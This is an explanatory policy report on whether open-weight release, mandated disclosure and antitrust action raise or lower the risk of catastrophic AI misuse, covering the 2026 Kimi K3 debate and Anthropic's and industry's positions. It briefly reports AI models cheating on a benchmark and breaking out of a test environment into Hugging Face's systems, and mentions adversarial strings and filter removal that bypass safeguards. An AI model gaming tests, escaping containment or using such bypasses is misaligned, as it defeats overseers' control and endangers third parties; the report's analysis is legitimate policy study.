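# How Open-Weight Release, Mandated Disclosure and Antitrust Action Affect the Risk of Catastrophic AI Misuse

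## The three policies and the risk they might change

Catastrophic misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) is the deliberate use of an AI model to cause mass casualties or damage on a similar scale, chiefly by biological or cyber attack. Three areas of government policy may change how likely it is. Governments can let developers publish their models for anyone to download, or discourage it. They can require developers to disclose how they built and tested those models. They can also enforce competition law (antitrust law in the United States) against the few companies that build the strongest models, or relax it so those companies can cooperate. Analysts disagree about whether each choice raises or lowers the risk, and much of the disagreement depends on quantities nobody has measured well.

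### What counts as catastrophic misuse

*California SB 53* (2025), a law catalogued in AGORA's database of AI legislation, sets the threshold for "catastrophic risk" at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The law applies to frontier models. This term usually means the most capable models at a given time, and the statute ties it to the computing power used in training.

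The statute's category is broader than misuse because it includes a model that escapes its developer's control without a human attacker. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) separates such cases from misuse by sorting risks into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic effects such as job losses. The distinction matters for policy because an attacker who wants help with a weapon can try several models and use the one that gives it, whereas a hospital or bank is exposed to malfunctions in whichever model it runs.

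Everyday crime also needs to be separated from catastrophic misuse. Fraud, blackmail and faked intimate images are common and well documented. Each case does far less harm than a catastrophe would, but together they can account for most of the total harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates that public access to a leading model of April 2026 adds about $68 billion a year in cyber harm, about 73% of it from phishing, fraudulent business email and commodity malware. That split reflects modelling choices more than measurement, but it shows how a policy could cut the total cost of AI-assisted crime without changing the risk of a mass-casualty attack.

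Researchers have almost no record of catastrophic misuse to study. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) wrote that downloadable models had not yet led to such misuse on a wide scale, but warned against treating this as evidence of safety. Estimates of the risk therefore rely on laboratory tests and expert judgement.

### Weights, training and safeguards

Today's general-purpose models are neural networks, in which layers of simple processing units pass numbers to one another. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight, and the weights together hold what the model has learned. During training, the network makes a prediction about a piece of text, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly more accurate. Training a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised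 chips, and Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The trained weights are stored as a file of numbers, which costs very little to copy.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to turn a raw model into a helpful assistant and to teach it to refuse dangerous requests. It needs far less computing power than the original training, so anyone who holds the weights can do it, including someone who wants to remove the refusals. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It needs only those outputs, so it works even when the stronger model's weights are secret. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have done it with as few as 1,000 examples.

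Safeguards are measures that stop or detect harmful use. Developers can build some into the model's weights by filtering dangerous material out of the training data or training the model to refuse. Others work outside the model, such as filters on requests and answers, monitoring for suspicious patterns, and account bans. A closed model, which people can reach only through services its developer controls, can have both kinds. Even with both, users sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into innocent-looking pieces.

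An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Whoever runs it can leave out the outer layer of safeguards, and fine-tuning can remove trained refusals. The developer also cannot recall the model. Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight release has "no undo button" and that licence terms against misuse are often hard to enforce.

### The range of each policy

Bengio and colleagues rank model releases on a scale from fully closed to fully open. At the closed end, the developer keeps the model entirely in-house. At the next levels, people can use the model through a single application, then through a programming interface that lets them build it into their own software, then through an interface that also lets them fine-tune it on the developer's servers. After that, users can download the weights. The two most open levels add the training data and code,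 first under a restrictive licence and then with no restrictions. For many models that people call "open source", developers release only the weights.

Governments can intervene anywhere on this scale. They could forbid open release above some level of capability, require tests before release, exempt open developers from reporting duties, or promote open models as a national goal. Özcan and colleagues favour a tiered system in which developers may release a model more widely once they have shown that doing so is safe.

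Disclosure varies in content and audience. The lightest form is a summary of safety tests. Heavier forms add a description of the safeguards, the sources of the training data, the training methods and, in the most extensive form, the data and code. The audience may be the public or a government office that keeps the information confidential, and California's law uses both. Disclosure is separate from the release of weights. Most open-weight developers withhold their training data, and a company could document its data while keeping its weights secret. Proposals in the US Congress also differ in content and audience. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* covers a measure that would have the Federal Trade Commission, a competition and consumer regulator, set disclosure rules for the largest models. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing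 the bipartisan AI regulation bill* examines another, which would combine published safety reports with accident reports to a federal centre and audits by licensed outside organisations.

Competition law includes both actions that split companies up and rules that let them work together. A court can break up a dominant company or order it to share assets with rivals, which for an AI developer might mean data, computing capacity or a model. Merger control and the policing of agreements between competitors are more routine. In September 2026 a lawsuit accused four leading developers of coordinating to slow AI development at the expense of paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Agencies can also publish guidance on which forms of cooperation they will tolerate. The American agencies withdrew theirs in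 late 2024, and Just Security, a legal-affairs outlet, says this worsened an existing reluctance to cooperate.

The most permissive option is a safe harbour, a rule that protects specified conduct from antitrust liability. Felstead (2025) surveys several designs that would cover joint safety testing and information sharing, and the legal outlet Lawfare suggests copying the existing exemption for sharing cybersecurity information. According to PRIA, a service that explains legislation, the U.S. Senate's proposed *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would protect companies that share information about AI security risks or agree to delay or limit a release. For an agreed delay, companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing beforehand and, if sued, prove that they had acted in good faith and only for security. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought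 to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported a later attempt to pass an exemption as part of defence legislation. Opponents include Hanley and Rao (2026), who in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse.

### A simple risk chain

A short multiplication shows where these policies could matter:

expected harm per year = people who try × share who get useful help × chance of success × harm per success, reduced by whatever defences prevent

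People who get no help from a model still count in the sum, at the lower chance of success they would have had anyway. The model's uplift is the difference between an attacker's chance of success with its help and without it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares uplift to adding rungs to a ladder. Every attacker has already built part of the ladder, AI supplies some more rungs, and the missing rungs separate the attacker from the harm.

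The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 200 people try each year, and that a new model raises each person's chance of success from 0.01% to 0.1%.

| Situation (invented numbers) | Calculation | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|
| No capable model exists | 200 × 0.01% | 0.02 |
| Safeguards stop 90% from getting help | 20 × 0.1% + 180 × 0.01% | 0.038 |
| Safeguards stop nobody | 200 × 0.1% | 0.2 |

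The guarded model adds 0.018 successes a year to the starting figure, and the unguarded one adds 0.18, ten times as much. The resulting totals are equivalent to one success about every 26 years with the guarded model and one every five years with the unguarded one.

Now suppose that an equally capable, unguarded model is already available. The expected number is 0.2 before the new model appears, so the release adds no marginal risk, which is the risk beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. Safeguards on the new model would also prevent nothing, because attackers would use the existing one. If the existing model were weaker and raised the chance of success only to 0.05%, the expected number would start at 0.1, and releasing the new model without safeguards would double it.

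Defence can offset the harm from a release. In the example, though, the unguarded release would be no worse than the guarded one only if defences made possible by open release alone prevented at least 81% of the harm.

Published models have the same basic structure. Anterola and colleagues multiply the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, subtract the result for a world without AI, and then apply a multiplier for the conditions of release. The multiplier is 1 for public access through a programming interface, less than 1 for restricted access, and potentially more than 1 for open weights, since users can copy the model, remove its safeguards and build it into automated tools. The multipliers are the team's own illustrative guesses, and the cyber calculation assumes no benefit to defenders.

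A single figure for the chance of success, such as 0.1%, also hides differences between the stages of an attack and between attackers. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues describe six stages, from planning to evading detection, and an attacker has to get through all of them. A chatbot helps most with information, so if the laboratory work and delivery remain very hard, even a lot of help with planning may leave the overall chance low. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that lone actors gain mainly information and troubleshooting, while organised groups can pool the skills and equipment needed to act on information. States gain less in relative terms because they start from a high level, though a modest improvement may matter more in their hands. A figure such as "90% stopped" also oversimplifies, since safeguards often slow people down without stopping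 them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) models them that way, assuming that novices will ask for the same help and spend longer getting round the safeguards.

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) used case studies, interviews and a forecasting survey to work through a chain of this kind for one scenario, an epidemic that an individual or a very small group starts with an engineered virus. Righetti asked what would happen if AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped attackers plan operations. Without further mitigations, the estimated yearly chance of such an epidemic rose from 0.15% to 1.0%. Most of the rise came from an increase in the number of people able to make a virus, from about 89,000 to about 981,000.

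Righetti's estimates are very uncertain. The 90% ranges are 0.02% to 1.4% before the change and 0.15% to 13% after it, so they overlap. Eleven reviewers, six of them subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records, gave medians of 0.1% before and 0.6% after. Their agreement on a roughly sixfold rise gives some support to the direction of the change, but they adjusted the inputs to Righetti's model rather than building their own. The invented example starts at 0.02 successes a year, about thirteen times Righetti's starting figure, and is not a forecast.

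### Where each policy acts on the chain

Each policy can push the risk in either direction.

| Policy | How it could raise the risk | How it could lower the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing weights | More attackers get help, because they can strip safeguards and work unobserved | More defenders can run, study and adapt strong models |
| Disclosure to the public | Training details help others build equal models; details of safeguards help attackers evade them | Outside researchers find weak safeguards and press developers to repair them |
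| Disclosure to government | Leaks expose sensitive details; paperwork gives false comfort | Officials learn of a dangerous capability early and prepare |
| Break-up or forced sharing | More companies hold dangerous models, and rivalry may squeeze spending on safeguards | No small group has sole control of the strongest systems |
| Safe harbour for cooperation | Large developers face less pressure from competitors to improve | Companies warn one another about attackers and hold back risky releases together |

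With the invented numbers, if cooperation between companies raised the share of attackers they stop from 90% to 95%, expected successes would fall from 0.038 to 0.029 a year. If competition led companies to cut corners and the share dropped to 80%, expected successes would rise to 0.056. Both changes are small next to the jump to 0.2 when safeguards stop nobody, and both disappear once an equally capable model without safeguards is available. The share of attackers who get help depends on the least guarded model that is good enough for the job, wherever its developer is based.

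Timing matters for the same reason. The preparation window is the time between when a capability appears in closed models and when it appears in open-weight ones. Defenders can use it to fix software, screen orders for synthetic DNA or stockpile vaccines. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that leading closed models were less than a year ahead. Publishing training methods might shorten the window by helping others catch up. An agreement between developers to delay a release might give defenders more time before the capability reaches anyone outside those developers.

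### Why the question became urgent in July 2026

On 17 July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 and said it planned to release the full weights by 27 July (Krywko, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*). Moonshot said K3 rivalled the best American models. If an open-weight model could come that close to the frontier, the preparation window might be much shorter than governments had assumed, and American safeguards would offer less protection. Within a week, British and American government testers published a joint early assessment, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026).

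Officials in Washington were already divided. White House adviser David Sacks had championed open weights, while others accused Chinese companies of copying American models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. The antitrust safe-harbour bill reached the Senate on 23 July, according to the American Institute of Physics' legislation tracker (*Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026*, 2026). An industry letter supporting open weights followed a day later (Shepard, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*).

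The same month, OpenAI models trying to cheat on a benchmark broke out of a test environment and breached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Axios presented the episode as a test of the argument that open weights are harder to control, but it is weak evidence for that argument because no person directed the attack and OpenAI keeps most of its models closed. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reported that by 28 July Silicon Valley was arguing over whether the United States should ban Chinese open models altogether.

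## The case for limiting access

Most people who want to limit access to the strongest AI models do not object to open release in general. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues wrote in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that open release had so far brought substantial net benefits in most software and AI development. The case for limits concerns models above some level of danger. It combines claims about attackers, published weights and the speed of defence, and a reader can accept some of these and reject others.

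### The argument step by step

The argument for limiting access starts from the premise that a few attackers could cause a catastrophe. Fraud does harm roughly in proportion to the number of fraudsters, but one person who releases a contagious virus could start a pandemic. For this reason, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* for non-proliferation, the policy of keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading to new actors.

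The more people have a model, the more likely it is that at least one of them has both the wish and the ability to kill on a large scale with its help. If a share p of the population fits that description and N people have the model, the chance is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p were one in ten million, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance would be about 63% with ten million users and about 10% with one million. A developer that used vetting to cut its users from ten million to one million should get the chance below 10%, because it would turn away suspicious applicants rather than people at random.

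Developers who publish a model's weights also lose the ability to monitor its use, and Seger and colleagues describe how much control they give up. A company can inspect the examples that customers submit for fine-tuning on its own servers, but it cannot see fine-tuning done on other people's hardware. Users could remove the safety filter on Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, by deleting one line of code. If a developer finds a flaw and issues a corrected version, an attacker has good reason to keep the old one.

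Publishing a model's weights can also weaken other companies' safeguards. Researchers used the weights of two open models, Vicuna-7B and LLaMA-2, to compute strings of characters that make a model comply with harmful requests. Seger and colleagues report that the method also worked against closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Withholding weights from the public doesn't guarantee control, however. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but someone leaked them a week later. A policy of limited access therefore has to include protection against theft.

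Supporters add that defenders could not catch up in time with some attacks, even if they had equally good tools. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the closed-model developer Anthropic, fears, for example, that a capable model could help people make pandemic viruses quickly, while defence would take years. If he is right, giving everyone the same model would help attackers before it helped defenders.

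If all these claims hold, a developer should keep the model behind a service in which staff can watch for misuse, refuse requests and close accounts, provided that the service's safeguards stop a good share of attackers and no equally capable model is available without safeguards.

The second condition rarely lasts. Seger and colleagues cite estimates that training GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, cost at least $4.6 million at the time, and that by September 2022 an equally powerful model could be trained for about $450,000. They therefore recommend holding back the most dangerous models "at least initially", until society can withstand them. Hendrycks and colleagues also present controls on release as a way to gain time. The law firm Mishcon de Reya takes a similar but more sceptical view. Its *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) accepts the security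 argument in principle, but predicts that theft and better open models will spread the capability anyway. The case for limiting access is therefore strongest when defenders have a definite use for the delay.

### Disclosure and cooperation

The same reasoning applies to information about models. An account of how someone defeated a safeguard could help an attacker as much as an overseer, so supporters of limited access would give such details to government and publish the rest. Anthropic (2026) proposed a similar division in a framework issued in June. Large developers would publish their safety procedures, a report on each major new model, and an overall risk report at least every six months. They could redact trade secrets and anything that would materially compromise public safety or security, but would have to note the nature of each redaction. They would report serious incidents to a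 government agency within 15 days, and those reports would be exempt from public-records laws.

A company could abuse redaction by treating an embarrassing result as sensitive. Anthropic proposes that an independent evaluator read the unredacted reports, examine the models and publish a review that also judges the redactions. This depends on evaluators who are skilled and financially independent, and Anthropic concedes that a mature evaluation industry does not yet exist.

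Competition law is relevant because an attacker banned by one company can open an account with another. Anthropic wants an antitrust safe harbour that would let developers share threat intelligence, methods of vetting users and examples of successful attempts to bypass safeguards. A joint slowdown would need broader antitrust relief. That idea gained prominence with *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter of 28 July 2026. The programmer Simon Willison noted that 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies signed it.

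### Anthropic's statement of 27 July 2026

Amodei set out Anthropic's position on open weights in a statement on the company's website ten days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3. Anthropic was by then the only frontier developer that had declined to sign the industry letter supporting open weights, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), and some critics had accused it of wanting a ban. Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban, and he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

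Officials were reportedly considering whether to stop American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Amodei objected that attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so they would still have the models, and the ban would mainly protect American developers from competition.

Misuse is also only his second concern, after the risk that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than the United States has and use them for military superiority or repression. That danger is the same whether or not the government publishes the weights, and he thinks the worst case may be a model trained in secret for its own army and security services.

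Two of the three measures Amodei asks for are tighter control of chips and chipmaking equipment going to China, which he considers the most direct answer to his main concern, and action against industrial-scale distillation. Distillation needs much less computing power than training from scratch, so Amodei believes it can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier, though not level with it. Many of the companies he has in mind publish their weights, so distillation also gives defenders everywhere less time to prepare.

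The measure most relevant to misuse is mandatory safety testing before release. It would apply to all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, from any country, and would cover cyber risks, biological risks and alignment (whether a model reliably does what its developers intend). Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Amodei wants test results to determine whether open models carry extra risk. He agrees with the industry letter that open weights widen access and strengthen competition, but rejects its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily favours defenders. He accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest.

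The July statement does not specify what should happen to a model that fails. A month earlier, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to aircraft and argued that government should be able to block or reverse a release that threatens public safety. Amodei explained that he had supported transparency laws while the risks were still unclear, but the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had convinced him that it was time for binding rules.

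For open-weight models, only the power to block a release would help, because no agency can reverse a download. Under one enforcement option in Anthropic's framework, the agency could act when an evaluation finds that a model, as deployed with its safeguards active, poses a significant risk of catastrophe. A closed model might pass this test because of its filters and monitoring, while an equally capable open model would have to pass without them. This option could end open release above the danger threshold, though it would not ban open weights as a category.

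Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, argued that Anthropic wants to ban everything that makes open models good. That overstates the reach of the testing proposal, which would not apply to less capable open models. The criticism applies better to the measures on chips and distillation, which would slow the companies that now publish the strongest open weights.

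### How other proposals for non-proliferation differ

Hendrycks and colleagues favor stricter limits on public release than Amodei does. They would prohibit in advance open-weight models with the skills of an expert virologist, while he would wait for test results. They also consider public release worse than theft by a rival state, because it leaves a capability "irreversibly proliferated". Amodei ranks the threats in nearly the opposite order, with the rival state first and the attacker with a downloaded model second.

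The two rankings differ partly because they concern different catastrophes. A government that steals a model gains power from it but has reasons to keep it from terrorists. Publication gives the model to both. The ranking in *Superintelligence Strategy* is therefore more relevant to the risk of catastrophic misuse. To restrain rival states, the paper relies mainly on deterrence.

They also disagree about enforcement. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer government testing combined with liability to a licensing system. Under liability, a developer pays for harm its model causes. Seger and colleagues listed liability, licensing and fines as options without choosing among them. Amodei wants an agency that can stop a release. Liability leaves developers more freedom, but it works only on those that courts can reach and that have enough money to pay. A small team could not compensate the victims of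 a pandemic, and a foreign company might ignore a judgment.

In 2023 Seger and colleagues wrote about models they expected soon, and thought that existing ones had arguably not crossed the threshold for the most extreme risks. They emphasized alternatives to open release more than the later authors did, such as releasing a model in stages or giving researchers and auditors enough access to study it without handing over the weights. They also asked developers to test a model with the changes an attacker might make, since testing only the original version can miss capabilities that fine-tuning adds.

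### The commercial interest of closed developers

Rules that restrict open-weight models would protect the companies that sell access to closed ones. Fortune (2026) reports that Sacks accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, by which he means using fear of AI to obtain rules that only Anthropic can easily meet. The venture capitalist Bill Gurley wrote that open weights compete "with their corporate economic strategy". The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights*, which quotes Gurley, points to a more direct interest, because the White House alleges that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable model.

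The Next Web also finds Anthropic inconsistent. On 12 June 2026 the American government ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not practically separate users by nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide. It protested that rival models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already offered the capability that worried officials. Supporters of open weights make a similar objection to a ban on Chinese models. The cases differ, however, because a company can still monitor a model it sells access to but not one it has published. The Next Web calls this distinction coherent and also "extremely convenient".

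In the July statement Amodei conceded that a ban would shield American companies from competition, but wrote that this "has never been my goal". He gave a fuller answer on X on 15 August, arguing that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow the leading companies and favour smaller ones. California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and the testing he wants would be stricter for frontier models than for those behind them. He also argued that AI concentrates power mainly because it needs so much computing capacity, so open weights only shift some of that power to whoever owns the most chips.

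Sacks was not persuaded and called the proposed regulator "a DMV for AI", after the American state offices that license drivers. He predicted that models would have to wait for approval while Chinese developers faced no such delay.

Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to check its claims, but it cannot show whether they are true. It also only partly explains the company's position, since Google and OpenAI depend on closed models too and both signed the industry letter, though each has released some open-weight models and Anthropic has released none. Commercial interest matters more in the details of a rule, where a small change in a threshold can decide which competitors bear the cost. Mishcon de Reya considers exempting smaller developers the right structure, but notes that large laboratories can absorb testing costs more easily and argues that AI companies should not set the thresholds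 alone.

The exemption also weakens safety, because a model's danger does not depend on its developer's revenue. Anthropic's June framework covers only developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A smaller company could publish a dangerous model without any of the required tests. Lighter testing for models behind the frontier has a similar weakness, because a model can remain dangerous after newer ones overtake it. Seger and colleagues wrote of "highly capable" models instead of "frontier" ones for this reason. Anthropic's framework allows for a later switch to a threshold based on capability. That would close the gap, but it would also impose testing on some of the small developers that the exemption is meant to protect.

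## The case for spreading access and power

The case for limiting access depends on a few companies keeping dangerous models away from attackers. Supporters of wider access doubt that the companies can do this reliably, and many consider such concentrated control dangerous in itself. Their best-known statement is Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, dated 24 July 2026. Supporters of open weights agree that the US government should not prohibit them, but they disagree about disclosure and antitrust.

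### The signers and their interests

The letter began with 25 signers, among them Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and the security company CrowdStrike. The Next Web reported that OpenAI, Google and SpaceX added their names over the following weekend, and by 3 August Microsoft counted more than 270 companies and organisations among the signers. Signing did not oblige anyone to publish a model, so developers that keep their best models closed could join without giving up much.

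Many of the early signers earn money when open models spread. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, Microsoft rents out computing power, and Hugging Face hosts the files. The venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in start-ups, many of which rely on cheap AI. Huxiu's *通篇不提中国AI的公开信* (2026), a Chinese business site's article whose title means "the open letter that never mentions Chinese AI", argues that losing Chinese open-weight models would push such start-ups towards expensive closed suppliers. It also notes that the American Innovators Network, a lobby group that the two firms led in founding in 2025, signed alongside them, so the list contains some double counting.

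The letter does not discuss China, but its timing suggests that the signers had China in mind. Three days earlier, according to Huxiu, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused Chinese developers of stealing from American closed models. He proposed sanctions and a rule requiring American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads the letter as an attempt to head off restrictions that the government might justify on safety grounds.

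### Claims about economics and national leadership

Only two of the letter's ten paragraphs are about safety and security. The rest argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies use advanced AI without paying frontier prices, that competition lowers costs, and that customers who hold their own copy of a model cannot be locked into one supplier. The letter presents these benefits as the way for the United States to lead in AI.

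These claims could all be true without changing the risk of a mass-casualty attack. A government might reasonably accept some extra risk in return for large economic benefits, but it would need to estimate both.

The letter's paragraph on distillation is an exception, because distillation affects how soon dangerous capabilities spread. The letter defends distillation as a long-established technique and calls for "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" against unlawful copying. Huxiu objects that the letter never explains where lawful distillation ends. The preparation window would be shorter if the law permitted more distillation.

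### The safety argument

The letter concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". Like Amodei, it accepts that developers cannot recall weights once they are released, so the two sides differ mainly over how dangerous keeping weights closed would be.

According to the letter, closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". It gives no examples, but the leak of Meta's first LLaMA model is one, and users regularly get closed models to answer requests they should refuse. Such cases show that a company's control is incomplete, though partial safeguards still stop some attackers. The letter's point is strongest against officials who assume that a closed model needs no outside scrutiny.

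The letter then argues that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, parts of a system whose breakdown disables everything that depends on them. The Open Markets Institute, a Washington group that campaigns against monopolies, had made a broader version of this argument a year earlier. Its *Submission to the Office of Science and Technology Policy's Request for Information* (2025) warned that government services, healthcare and finance were coming to depend on a handful of companies, which left whole societies vulnerable to foreign attack.

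The shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 showed how quickly such a failure can happen, although a government order caused it rather than an attacker. Three days later, in a letter quoted by The Next Web, roughly 100 cybersecurity leaders demanded that the government reverse the order, which they said had "taken the best models away from defenders". They wanted a closed model back on sale, so their protest supports wide access more than releasing weights. Still, if defenders had already downloaded copies, an order to one company could not have switched them off.

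Having several AI developers makes it less likely that defenders lose access to every model, but more likely that a thief steals one. Suppose, for illustration, that each developer has a 10% chance of being offline during a crisis and a separate 10% chance each year of having its weights stolen. Going from one developer to five independent ones cuts the chance that defenders have no model in a crisis from 10% to 0.001%, but raises the yearly chance that at least one model is stolen from 10% to about 41%. Publishing the weights is the extreme case of both effects, because nobody can then switch the model off and attackers can download it instead of stealing it.

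Supporters also expect outside researchers to find flaws that developers miss. The letter compares open-weight models to open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect and repair. Huxiu considers the comparison faulty, because a programmer can read source code line by line, whereas a model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read in that way. People can run tests on open weights instead. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, argues that open weights are not enough and that science and society need fully open-source models.

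Outside testing is valuable, and closed developers can prevent it. When Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected that independent experts could not evaluate the company's claims about it. Governments were basing decisions on such claims, so an exaggeration or an oversight could have led to the wrong policy.

Open testing affects misuse less directly. When researchers find a way around a closed model's safeguards, the developer can repair them for every user at once, but repairs to an open-weight model do little to stop an attacker who already has a copy. Open testing therefore helps against misuse mainly by showing how dangerous a model is and which safeguards might work on other models.

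The letter adds that defenders need "models with comparable capabilities" to those that attackers use. The argument is strongest for cybersecurity, where defenders can use a model to find and fix software weaknesses before anyone exploits them. A closed model may also refuse such work because it resembles an attack, as American models did when Hugging Face investigated the July breach of its systems.

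Anthropic's answer is Project Glasswing, which gives vetted organisations early use of its cyber models without handing over the weights. This might be enough for a large software company, but a small hospital or a foreign utility may never pass the vetting, and the supplier or its government can withdraw access later. The letter does not mention biological weapons, so it does not address Amodei's fear about engineered viruses.

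The most far-reaching argument is that whoever controlled the only powerful models could use them against people who had nothing comparable to defend themselves with. On this point, the letter says only that concentration leaves critical technology with "a few providers". Andy Konwinski (2026), a co-founder of the data company Databricks, goes further in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, writing that "broad participation is how we avoid catastrophic failure". He proposes a research commons with enough computing power to work at the frontier, which would require much more than the release of weights.

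Supporters' examples mostly concern censorship and political power. Open Markets Institute recalls that Amazon stopped hosting WikiLeaks under pressure from a US senator, and accuses X and Meta of using AI to identify political dissidents and ban accounts. These abuses are serious but fall far short of mass casualties, and the least developed part of the case is how one could lead to the other.

The letter asks for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". This works for fraud because a government can observe the damage and respond. For an engineered pandemic, the first real-world demonstration would be the catastrophe itself. If laboratory results also count as demonstration, the letter comes close to Amodei's proposal for testing before release, since it too praises rigorous evaluation and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. But it leaves open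 whether testing should be compulsory and what should happen to a model that fails.

### The division over disclosure and antitrust

Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, and Andreessen Horowitz are both among the first 25 signers in Nvidia's copy of the letter (2026). The signers ask the government to expand access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. The letter contains no proposals for disclosure duties or antitrust enforcement, which is partly why both organizations could sign it.

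Mozilla wants both openness and strong rules. When the White House requested advice on AI policy, Mozilla put openness, competition and accountability together as the first priority. Mark Surman, Mozilla's president, wrote in Fortune (2026) that transparency "is what can make AI safe and accountable by design". *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI*, a joint report by Mozilla and the Open Markets Institute, urges regulators to block mergers, break up dominant companies and guarantee rivals fair access to computing power.

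In its 2025 submission, Open Markets called for forced sales of business lines that create conflicts of interest, such as cloud computing, and for regulation of the cloud as a public utility. It also wanted public investment in open-source AI that is "fully transparent about model weights and training data". It argued mainly on the grounds of fair competition, free speech and authors' rights, though it also mentioned security. By its figures, Google, Amazon and Microsoft together held two-thirds of the cloud market, and Nvidia held 90% of the graphics processor market. All four companies later signed the open-weights letter, so Mozilla was campaigning alongside companies whose power it wants regulators to curb.

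People who want to restrain large companies disagree about which tools to use. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), two legal scholars, argue that an unregulated AI oligopoly harms national security as well as the economy, but they expect rules set in advance to work better than antitrust cases brought afterwards.

Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, wants investigations and legislation. On 4 October 2026 she dismissed a voluntary "constitution" that AI executives had signed at the White House, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). Khan said that self-regulation by large technology companies had been "a proven failure" and that Congress should act as it had for railroads, pharmaceuticals and nuclear power. Pharmaceuticals and nuclear power are awkward precedents for open release,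 because drug companies and nuclear operators need official approval before they can sell or operate. That requirement is closer to Amodei's proposal than to the letter's.

Other supporters of open weights want government to do much less. Andreessen Horowitz campaigned in 2024 against SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. Sacks objects to limits on closed models too. When the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad rollout of GPT-5.6 in June 2026, he warned that the United States would depart from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", as quoted in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

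Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the White House's National Economic Council, gave the clearest statement of this view on antitrust. He told an antitrust conference on 26 March 2026 that "concentration does not seem to be a problem here right now", according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). As evidence, he cited at least five frontier laboratories, which he said overtook one another on some benchmark every week, and he advised enforcers to be wary of intervening.

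This was a change from the administration's earlier tone. Godoy reported for Reuters that Gail Slater, then head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, had called each layer of the AI industry a legitimate area for inquiry, especially where companies might shut rivals out of key inputs. The administration forced Slater out in February 2026, according to Semafor.

Baasch and the Open Markets Institute can both be right about the facts, because Baasch counts the companies that build models, while Open Markets also counts those that supply chips and computing power. Five laboratories may compete fiercely and still depend on the same few suppliers. Open weights would do little to reduce that dependence, since anyone who downloads a large model still needs hardware to run it.

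The two groups' policies would also give governments different information about misuse. Mozilla and its allies want developers to reveal more about their models, which gives overseers more to check but may also give rivals more to copy. With open weights and few mandates, overseers and rivals would both get much less of this information, and officials would have to learn about a model's dangers mostly by testing it after release.

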